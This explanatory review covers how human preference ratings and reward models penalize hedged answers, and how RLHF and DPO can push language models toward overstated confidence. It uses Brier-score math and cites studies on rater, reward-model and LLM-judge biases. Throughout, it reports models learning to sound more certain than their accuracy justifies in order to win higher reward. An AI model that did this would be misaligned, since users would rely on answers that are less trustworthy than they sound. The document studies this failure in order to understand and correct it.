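# Combining calibration rewards with human preference ratings that favor assertive answers

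## Preference rewards, calibration rewards and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After learning from a large body of text, it usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A preference reward reflects which answers human raters like better. A calibration reward reflects whether the confidence a model states matches how often it is right. A developer may well want both, but they can rank the same pair of answers in opposite order.

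Suppose a user asks what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers questions like this correctly 60% of the time. It could write "It opened in 1889" or "It opened in 1889, but I'm only about 60% sure." Raters tend to mark down answers that admit doubt, so a preference reward favors the first answer. A calibration reward favors the second, but only on average. Suppose the penalty for each answer is the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the unhedged answer is treated as 100% confident. The tower did open in 1889, so on this question the unhedged answer gets no penalty and the hedged one gets 0.16. Over ten such questions, with six right and four wrong, the unhedged answers get a total penalty of 4, while the hedged ones get 2.4 (six penalties of 0.16 and four of 0.36).

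Here p is the true chance that the model's answer is correct, and c is the confidence the model states beside it. In the cautious answer both are 0.6. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain about an answer even though the answer is either right or wrong. In practice p is the share of right answers among questions that the model cannot tell apart.

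### From raters' choices to a preference reward

The usual way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to score well with that reward model. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages, along with training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

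Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, often on a graded scale that training later reduces to a binary choice. The preferred answer need not be correct. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, it only has to beat the other answer, and both may be wrong. Raters also have known biases, such as favoring longer answers or answers that agree with what the user already believes.

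*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real pair of answers as its running example. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater chose the second answer, but it was also correct and more complete, so this choice alone doesn't show whether the rater valued the caveat. Isolating a preference for assertive wording requires pairs of answers with the same content.

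The reward model turns such choices into scores. It is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer leads by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, its chance is 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them, and a preference reward has no natural zero.

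The assertiveness bonus, b, is the difference in r between two answers with the same content, one of which sounds more certain. If raters pick the more certain-sounding version over the hedged one 60% of the time, then b = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

In the last step, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments, and a language model that drifts far enough will learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Liu and colleagues show that the exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales. For two answers that differ only in wording, training therefore multiplies the odds of the flat one by e^(b/τ). With b = 0.405 and τ = 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a model that began by writing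 the two versions equally often would end up writing the flat one 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but a mild preference among raters can become a near-uniform habit in a model in this way.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which avoids the need for a separate reward model by rewriting the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, so the model directly learns any preference the raters had for assertive wording.

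### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Calibration is perfect when this match holds at every confidence level, so that a share c of the answers with stated confidence c is correct.

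No finite set of answers can test every possible value of c. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, commonly ten bins of width 0.1, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is for ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
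|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.17, and nearly all of it comes from the five answers at 0.9. Ten answers are far too few for real use. The bin at 0.2 holds only one answer, so its gap is 0.8 if that answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, even if 0.2 was a sensible confidence.

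A deeper weakness of ECE is that a model can get a perfect score without helping a reader tell which answers to trust. Five of the ten answers are right, so a model that gave each one a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of exactly 0. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers above have an AUROC of 0.64, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would give an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, evaluated 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and found ECE and AUROC nearly uncorrelated when they read confidence from the models' wording.

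### Token probabilities, stated numbers and wording

That last detail matters, because the literature uses "confidence" for at least three different measurements.

One measure of confidence, used by Tao and colleagues, is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its response. It measures how predictable the wording was to the model. This is related to whether the claim is true but not the same, since a model may be sure of a fact and still have several ways to phrase it.

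Another is the number a model writes when a prompt asks for one, such as "60%". This is c.

The third measure of confidence is wording. Hedges such as "might", "perhaps" or "probably" signal doubt, while emphatic markers such as "clearly", "definitely" or "certainly" signal confidence. A flat statement contains neither. These examples come from word lists in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which ignores matches that directly follow a negation, so "not clearly" does not count as emphasis.

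Researchers have to convert a phrase such as "I am not very sure" into a number, such as 0.3, before they can compute an ECE from it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual methods: people assign values to phrases, a small data set supplies a mapping, or another language model reads the sentence and scores it. Each method adds its own error. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave eleven expressions of uncertainty to 19 models and found that the models systematically assigned higher probabilities than people do to negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable".

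A model could still use hedges consistently, even if it doesn't use them as people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 data sets. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged these estimates over all sentences containing a given hedge. The averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same task, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16, but the errors rose to 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. The ranking of hedges from weak to strong looked more stable across tasks, but for most models much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and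 Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

The three measurements also give different results for the same models. Tao and colleagues found that confidence measured from wording scored roughly 10% better on ECE and AUROC than confidence measured from token probabilities or stated numbers. They scored wording with a judge model that they had checked only on a small scale, so the size of that advantage is less certain than the disagreement between the measures.

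The strongest evidence for keeping them apart comes from a single small model. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one, so the model can't know whether it is in the blue one. The model expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it had to choose its wording ("is" or "might"), in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5, even though any score below 5 counted as uncertain. Amplifying 20 internal features that drive uncertain wording repaired 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 errors in the numeric score. The percentages may not hold for larger models, or for this one with its reasoning mode switched on. Still, a training method could easily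 have the same effect, correcting the wording while leaving the scores almost unchanged. A result about hedges is therefore weak evidence about c, and vice versa.

### Why the Brier score is best at c = p

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Statisticians sometimes call such gaming "hedging", as in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Here the word means reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, which is nearly the opposite of an honest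 "I'm not sure".

The Brier score is the squared difference between c and the outcome, the same charge as in the Eiffel Tower example. An answer is right with probability p and then costs (1 − c)². It is wrong with probability 1 − p and then costs c². The expected score is

E = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

and its derivative with respect to c is

dE/dc = −2p(1 − c) + 2(1 − p)c = 2(c − p).

The derivative of the expected Brier penalty is zero only when the stated confidence c equals the probability p that the answer is correct. The second derivative is 2, which is positive, so the expected penalty is lowest at c = p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

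Rearranging gives E = p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term comes from not knowing the answer, and no choice of c can reduce it. The second is the added penalty for misstating the chance of being correct. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.25 for 0.7, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.40 for 1. Because the curve is very flat near its lowest point, exaggerating by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, and even a small preference reward for sounding sure can outweigh that.

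Other natural-looking formulas fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference as an example of an improper score. At p = 0.6 its expected penalty is 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c = 0.6 − 0.2c, which keeps falling as c rises to 1. A model under that penalty would do best to claim certainty whenever it was right more than half the time. The zero-one score depends only on whether c is on the correct side of one half, so it treats 0.6 and 0.99 alike. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this score is proper but not strictly proper.

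To use the Brier score as a reward, one flips its sign and multiplies it by a weight, λ. A right answer given with confidence c then receives −λ(1 − c)², and a wrong one receives −λc². A correctness reward gives a right answer a fixed amount, A, regardless of c. Damani and colleagues train on the sum of the two, with A and λ both equal to 1. For a given answer, neither A nor λ moves the best c away from p, the probability that the answer is right, because A is the same at every c and λ only rescales the Brier score. A bonus b that grows with c does move it. This bonus can apply to a stated number as well as to wording, since *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models scored the same answer higher when a high confidence number was attached.

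## How much raters and reward models favor confident answers

The main studies of people rating AI answers do not quite isolate how much raters favor an assertive tone. They vary the tone of whole answers or search existing preference data for hedges, and other features of the answers change along with the tone. Reward models have been tested more cleanly because they can score any number of rewritten answers.

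### Raters and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write a total of 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They varied the tone with instructions that raters could not see. One told a model to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Another asked for authoritative, persuasive answers, as if from someone very knowledgeable, and two more varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and how complex each output was.

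Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and for complexity the correlation was 0.53. Outputs written under the cautious instruction got the worst ratings, while the assertive instruction improved ratings only slightly.

Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings. Good answers may strike people as more assertive. Separate groups gave the two scores, so no single rater's mood affected both, but both groups may have responded to the same good qualities. An attention check in the same paper shows how easily raters' judgment of one quality can affect their judgment of another. When an answer belonged to a different prompt, raters marked it as less factual, although its truth did not depend on the prompt.

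Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, a refusal lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The finding about factual errors is better supported, because the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves and left refusals out of the comparison. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, with a larger shortfall for assertive outputs and a smaller one for cautious outputs. They marked more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs written with no extra instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. A rater who cares only about accuracy may therefore still reward assertive answers, because the tone makes their mistakes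 harder to notice.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four existing public preference data sets, including OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

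In direct pairings, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but do not favor certainty. However, hedged and emphatic texts did about equally badly against plain ones, so if each kind of wording had one fixed effect, raters would have chosen the two about equally often when they were paired. Raters chose the emphatic texts more often, so noise or differences in content must account for some of the gaps.

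The penalty is easier to judge as a value of b. If "9% less often" means a split of 45.5 to 54.5, then b = ln(54.5/45.5), or about 0.18. If it means that hedged texts won 0.91 times as often as plain ones, b is about 0.09. Both values are small, but with τ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, training would raise the share of flat answers from 50% to 86% or 72%, respectively. These values may overstate the effect of wording, because writers tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

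Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, with data through June 2026, also found that better-calibrated responses were slightly less likely to win. People in the UK and US talked to two anonymous models about a topic of their choice and picked a winner. Across 49,383 votes on 51 models, a response's odds of winning were multiplied by 0.91 for each standard deviation by which it was better calibrated, which would turn an even contest into one that it wins 48% of the time. Flattery raised the odds by a factor of 1.13, and success at the user's goal raised them by a factor of 1.28.

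However, a language model scored these features, and it could only estimate how much confidence each response deserved. Prolific also reports a failed attempt to explain the votes, which is a reason to be cautious about simple explanations based on hedging. A language model given people's choices generated reasons for them, including that the winner committed to a recommendation. When a model then scored the same features without access to the votes, adding those scores made predictions of the winner 1.4 percentage points worse.

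### Doubtful advisers and uncertain advice

Psychologists have controlled the wording more tightly, using human advisers and statistical models instead of chatbots. Earlier work on the "confidence heuristic" found that people often assume a more confident adviser knows more. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) asked whether people dislike advisers who express doubt or advice that is itself uncertain. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events.

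Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes the wordings researchers tested. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think", while others said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win. Separately, the researchers varied the advice itself, which could give the Cubs a 57% chance of winning, call them "more likely" to win, or predict a range, such as 197 to 217 points in a basketball game. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

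Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure". They did not give lower ratings to advice that used percentages, ranges or "more likely", and sometimes rated it above predictions stated without uncertainty. When participants chose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

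In a follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured how people used advice across 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. Participants first made a prediction, most often about a sports game. They then saw a best guess, usually from a statistical model, either alone or with a range and the chance that the result would fall inside it. In most of the studies, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

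These findings conflict less with the preference data than they seem to. Typical hedges in the study by Zhou and colleagues are "I'm not sure", "maybe" and "perhaps", which are closer to the unpopular adviser's wording than to a forecast of 57%. Human raters may therefore penalize a model less for writing "60%" beside its answer than for writing "I'm not sure".

However, that inference is shaky for two reasons. First, nobody can know the result of tomorrow's game, so a forecast of 57% doesn't make the adviser look ignorant. The year the Eiffel Tower opened is a matter of record, so a model that gives 60% for it reveals a gap in its knowledge. Second, according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge on the 2018 studies, participants viewed probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favorably than ones close to 50%, because they found them more informative. That preference is sensible when the adviser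 does know more, but in training it would also reward a model for raising c while p stays the same.

### How reward models score hedges and confidence numbers

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on the same preference data. They gave it questions like "What is the capital of X?" with replies built from 30 common templates, such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

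The main test of numerical confidence scores comes from Leng and colleagues. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have one response labeled better and one labeled worse. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the responses, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. Some comparisons paired a response with an identical copy that had a different score, so only the score could affect the result.

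Reward models consistently preferred the high number, even on the worse responses, where the low one was more appropriate. When the better response had the low number and the worse response had the high one, they picked the worse response much more often than they did without numbers. The pattern appeared to varying degrees in every reward model that Leng and colleagues tested, and also in a model trained with DPO. It weakened when they removed the instruction and left only the numbers. Part of the effect may therefore come from the instruction, which defined the number as confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response. Under that definition, a score of 2 on advice about cleaning a car could look like an admission that the advice is poor.

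Reward models probably did not learn this preference from raters who compared confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that the data sets used to train reward models generally contain neither requests for such scores nor answers that state them. The models may have carried over a preference they learned from answers with ordinary hedges.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful and most recent test of hedged wording in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on questions with known answers from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The flat version read "The answer is" followed by the answer, while the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

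They also describe how a good reward model should rank answers. An unhedged correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, any correct answer should score higher than any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer should score higher than an unhedged wrong one. Favoring unhedged wording is therefore reasonable when the answer is right, and the Brier score also favors higher confidence in a right answer. It becomes a problem when unhedged wrong answers score higher than hedged wrong ones, or when unhedged wording makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

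Hedging the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops from 9.4 to 30.6 points for individual models. On the mathematics questions, none of the five scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one even half the time. When both answers were wrong, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged one higher on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions and on at most 10% of the questions in every other collection.

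The reward models' preference for flat wording sometimes depended on whether doubt was appropriate. Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which a reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those on which it did not. On a collection of questions with plausible wrong answers, one model, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored the flat correct answer above the hedged one 85% of the time in the first group and 24% in the second. This result was close to the ideal behavior, but it was the exception. On every other collection, the four newer models preferred flat wording at least 79% of the time, even where they had ranked the answers wrongly.

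In a related test, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then checked whether that label was higher on questions where the model could pick out the right answer. The correlation ranged from 0.35 for the best model to almost zero for the worst.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models to grade answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to test whether hedges and emphatic phrases affect these models' judgments. In one part, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and must decide whether the model's answer is correct. In the other, it is given a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction and must pick the correct one. The researchers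 had GPT-4o insert common hedges or emphatic phrases into the answers, and people checked that the edited answers read naturally and kept their meaning.

The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent. The first three columns cover GPT-4's correct answers to factual questions, and the last two cover pairs of responses to instructions.

| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct one hedged |
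|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. Some of the inserted hedges are strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge might treat as declining to answer. Still, the pairs in the last column show the same tendency in all five judges. Emphatic phrases usually lowered accuracy too, but by less.

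Biases this large can reverse the ranking of two systems. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8%.

Larger models were generally harder to sway, and all five judges are now several generations old, so current models may do better. But among the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the oldest had the smallest drop in accuracy, 9.4 points, although its accuracy was also lower to begin with.

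### A penalty on doubt

In wording, the bias is mainly a penalty on doubt, not a bonus for certainty. Plain answers did better than emphatic ones in the preference data, in the OpenAssistant reward model and with most of the language-model judges. So b is positive between a hedged answer and a plain one, but probably negative between a plain answer and one that opens with "I'm 100% certain". A preference reward with this bias would push a model toward plain statements more than toward emphatic ones.

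Readers don't take a plain statement as neutral. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that drops its hedges therefore conveys near-certainty even without emphatic words, which can hurt its calibration.

It is still unclear how much raters and reward models favor higher stated confidence numbers. Leng and colleagues compared high scores with low ones, which can't distinguish a bonus for high numbers from a penalty on low ones. Their test also did not distinguish 7 from 9. The change in reward between c = 0.7 and c = 0.9 matters for training because the Brier penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny.

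### Whether reward models exaggerate the bias

The best evidence that reward models exaggerate raters' preference for confident answers comes from the OpenAssistant reward model, because its training data are available for comparison. Raters in those data chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones, while the model's average scores imply that raters would almost never choose hedged ones. But the two figures describe different kinds of text. A hedge is a few words in a longer answer in the preference data, and most of a very short reply in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

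Fein and colleagues included the same reward model among their five. Given full sentences, it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one only 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the collection. A steady gap of 5.89 would have put that figure near 100%. So the model probably exaggerates raters' preference for confident answers, but by much less than its scores on the short replies suggest.

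EMBER allows human and language model judges to be compared on the same material. Nine people judged 100 of the factual answers with the reference answer at hand, three people for each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for emphatic ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. These figures mix correct and incorrect answers, so they should be compared with the language models' accuracy on the same mixture. The published results, weighted by the number of answers of each type, show that hedges lowered accuracy by about 26 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for GPT-4o and 1 for Llama-3-70B, and did not lower it for GPT-4-turbo.

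Some judges reacted to hedges far more than people did, and others reacted about as little as people. With only 100 answers, chance could hide a human penalty of a few points, but it is very unlikely to hide one of 26. The people in this comparison could also look up the right answer. Raters who write preference data often can't, and the missed errors in the study by Hosking and colleagues suggest that tone matters more to them.

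The newer reward models' near-unanimous preference for flat wording doesn't prove that they exaggerate the human bias, because the percentages count which answer scored higher and ignore by how much. A reward model that had learned the human bias exactly, with b = 0.18, would also score the flat version higher every time, while correctly predicting that only about 55% of raters would prefer it. The drop in accuracy is more informative, because a hedge can reverse a ranking only if it lowers the score by more than being correct raises it. That happened in more than a fifth of the comparisons on average. It shows that these reward models put too much weight on hedges relative to correctness, but raters who miss factual errors in assertive answers may do the same. Reward models probably do exaggerate the human bias in many cases, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much.

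## What preference training does to calibration

Preference training with a reward model that favors confident answers can leave a language model's calibration intact, either because the training is too light to matter or because the model becomes accurate enough to justify its extra confidence. Researchers test this by comparing the same model before and after preference training, and the results depend heavily on which kind of confidence they measure. Token probabilities, which users rarely see, often become less well calibrated. The confidence levels that models state in their answers change less than the literature suggests, mainly because they were already far too high.

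### Token probabilities

Before preference training, a model's token probabilities are often well calibrated, because its earlier training uses a proper scoring rule. In pretraining, and in supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the loss for each token is −log π, where π is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the answer to an exam question is either A or B, and B is right in a share q of the cases that the model can't tell apart. If the model gives B a probability of π, its expected loss is

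−q log π − (1 − q) log(1 − π)

which is lowest at π = q. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a theory which predicts that base models, meaning models that have only had pretraining, will be calibrated when they answer without reasoning first. In its tests even models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated.

Reinforcement learning has a different objective. In a quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated. They then set its temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are, to 2.5. This raises each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results, so with two options a probability of 95% becomes 76%. This one setting largely fixed the model's calibration on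 several separate tasks.

Changing the temperature never changes which option the model rates most likely. If it repairs the calibration, training has mostly exaggerated the differences between the options' probabilities, and those probabilities still contain the information about which answers to trust. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that a temperature change could not undo.

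OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the problem widely known with two plots showing that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF than before it. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) start from that observation in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They asked four open models multiple-choice questions, mostly from general-knowledge, medical and science exams, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. The three models trained with DPO were right 62% to 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.20. Fitting a separate temperature to each model removed only 42% to 60% of that error, so uniformly exaggerated confidence explains only part of it.

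Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration universal among models trained on preferences, but their choice of models weakens that claim. They chose ones that were notably badly calibrated, and rejected Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. Their ECE figures show how bad the problem can get but are weak evidence of how common it is.

*Trained on Tokens* is better designed to show which training stage harms calibration. It compares the Mistral-7B base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper measures confidence from the model's probabilities for distinct answers, regardless of phrasing, so the result doesn't depend on a change of style.

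### Why DPO leaves probabilities free to drift

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the DPO loss itself explains this. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ(τ log(s_w / s_l))

where s is an answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the starting model, and τ is again the weight of the drift penalty. Only the ratio s_w / s_l appears. Suppose the starting model writes answer A 30% of the time, answer B 30% of the time and something else otherwise. If training makes A nine times as likely as B, the loss is the same whether A ends up at 54% and B at 6%, or A at 9% and B at 1%. Nothing ties either figure for A to its chance of being right.

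The loss constrains the relative probabilities, but they can still become extreme, because a small τ makes the model choose a mildly preferred answer almost every time, as in the earlier example with τ = 0.1. Xie and colleagues used τ = 0.05 in their experiment. With that value, if 60% of raters preferred A to B, a model that began by writing the two equally often would come to choose A over B 99.97% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this pattern preference collapse, and they think it also affects exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

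The DPO formula shows that DPO has no mechanism for keeping probabilities calibrated. It doesn't quite support the stronger claim by Xie and colleagues that DPO has to push a model toward overconfidence to predict preferences well. How far the collapse spreads to factual questions depends on how the model generalizes, which only an experiment can settle.

### Stated numbers

Leng and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence before and after preference training. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with an ordinary reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF). They asked both versions questions from six data sets and told them to add a confidence score from 0 to 10. In one format the model answered immediately, and in the other it reasoned step by step first.

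The paper concludes that PPO made calibration worse, but in its results for Llama 3, calibration as measured by expected calibration error (ECE) improved in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The table covers the six comparisons in which the model answered immediately.

| Data set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
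| School mathematics | 12.2% | 11.0% | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| Science exams | 87.3% | 91.1% | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.966 | 0.979 |
| Common sense | 71.8% | 76.4% | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.926 | 0.937 |
| Popular misconceptions | 41.1% | 46.5% | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.873 | 0.890 |
| Counting objects | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Professional exams | 48.0% | 50.5% | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.911 | 0.912 |

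Leng and colleagues report the accuracy and the ECE, and the last two columns are calculated from them. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. The table overstates the average confidence of any model that is underconfident in some bins.

Calculated this way, average confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, though never by more than 0.023. Accuracy rose in 10 of them, usually by more. The biggest change came in school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, where accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, while average confidence rose from 0.985 to 0.996. So PPO made the model state higher confidence, as expected from the bias in reward models, but ECE still fell because the model was right more often.

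The "before" columns matter more than the changes because they show that most of this model's overconfidence was present before preference training, which therefore can't have caused it. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model already stated an average confidence between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the data set and format. Its stated confidence was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.65.

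Leng and colleagues found similar results in the other models they tested. When Mistral-7B answered immediately, PPO raised its ECE on five of the six data sets, but by 0.017 at most. A DPO version of Mistral-7B had a higher ECE than the supervised version in six of 12 comparisons and a lower ECE in the other six. A DPO version of Llama-3-8B had a lower ECE than the supervised version in 10 of 12. They also plotted how often Tulu 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave each confidence score. The supervised version spread its scores fairly widely, while the DPO version mostly gave high ones.

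*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) is sometimes taken as a more hopeful sign, because it shows that RLHF models can state fairly sensible confidence levels. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. But all the models had been through RLHF, and the result would be the same if RLHF had harmed both measures and harmed token probabilities more.

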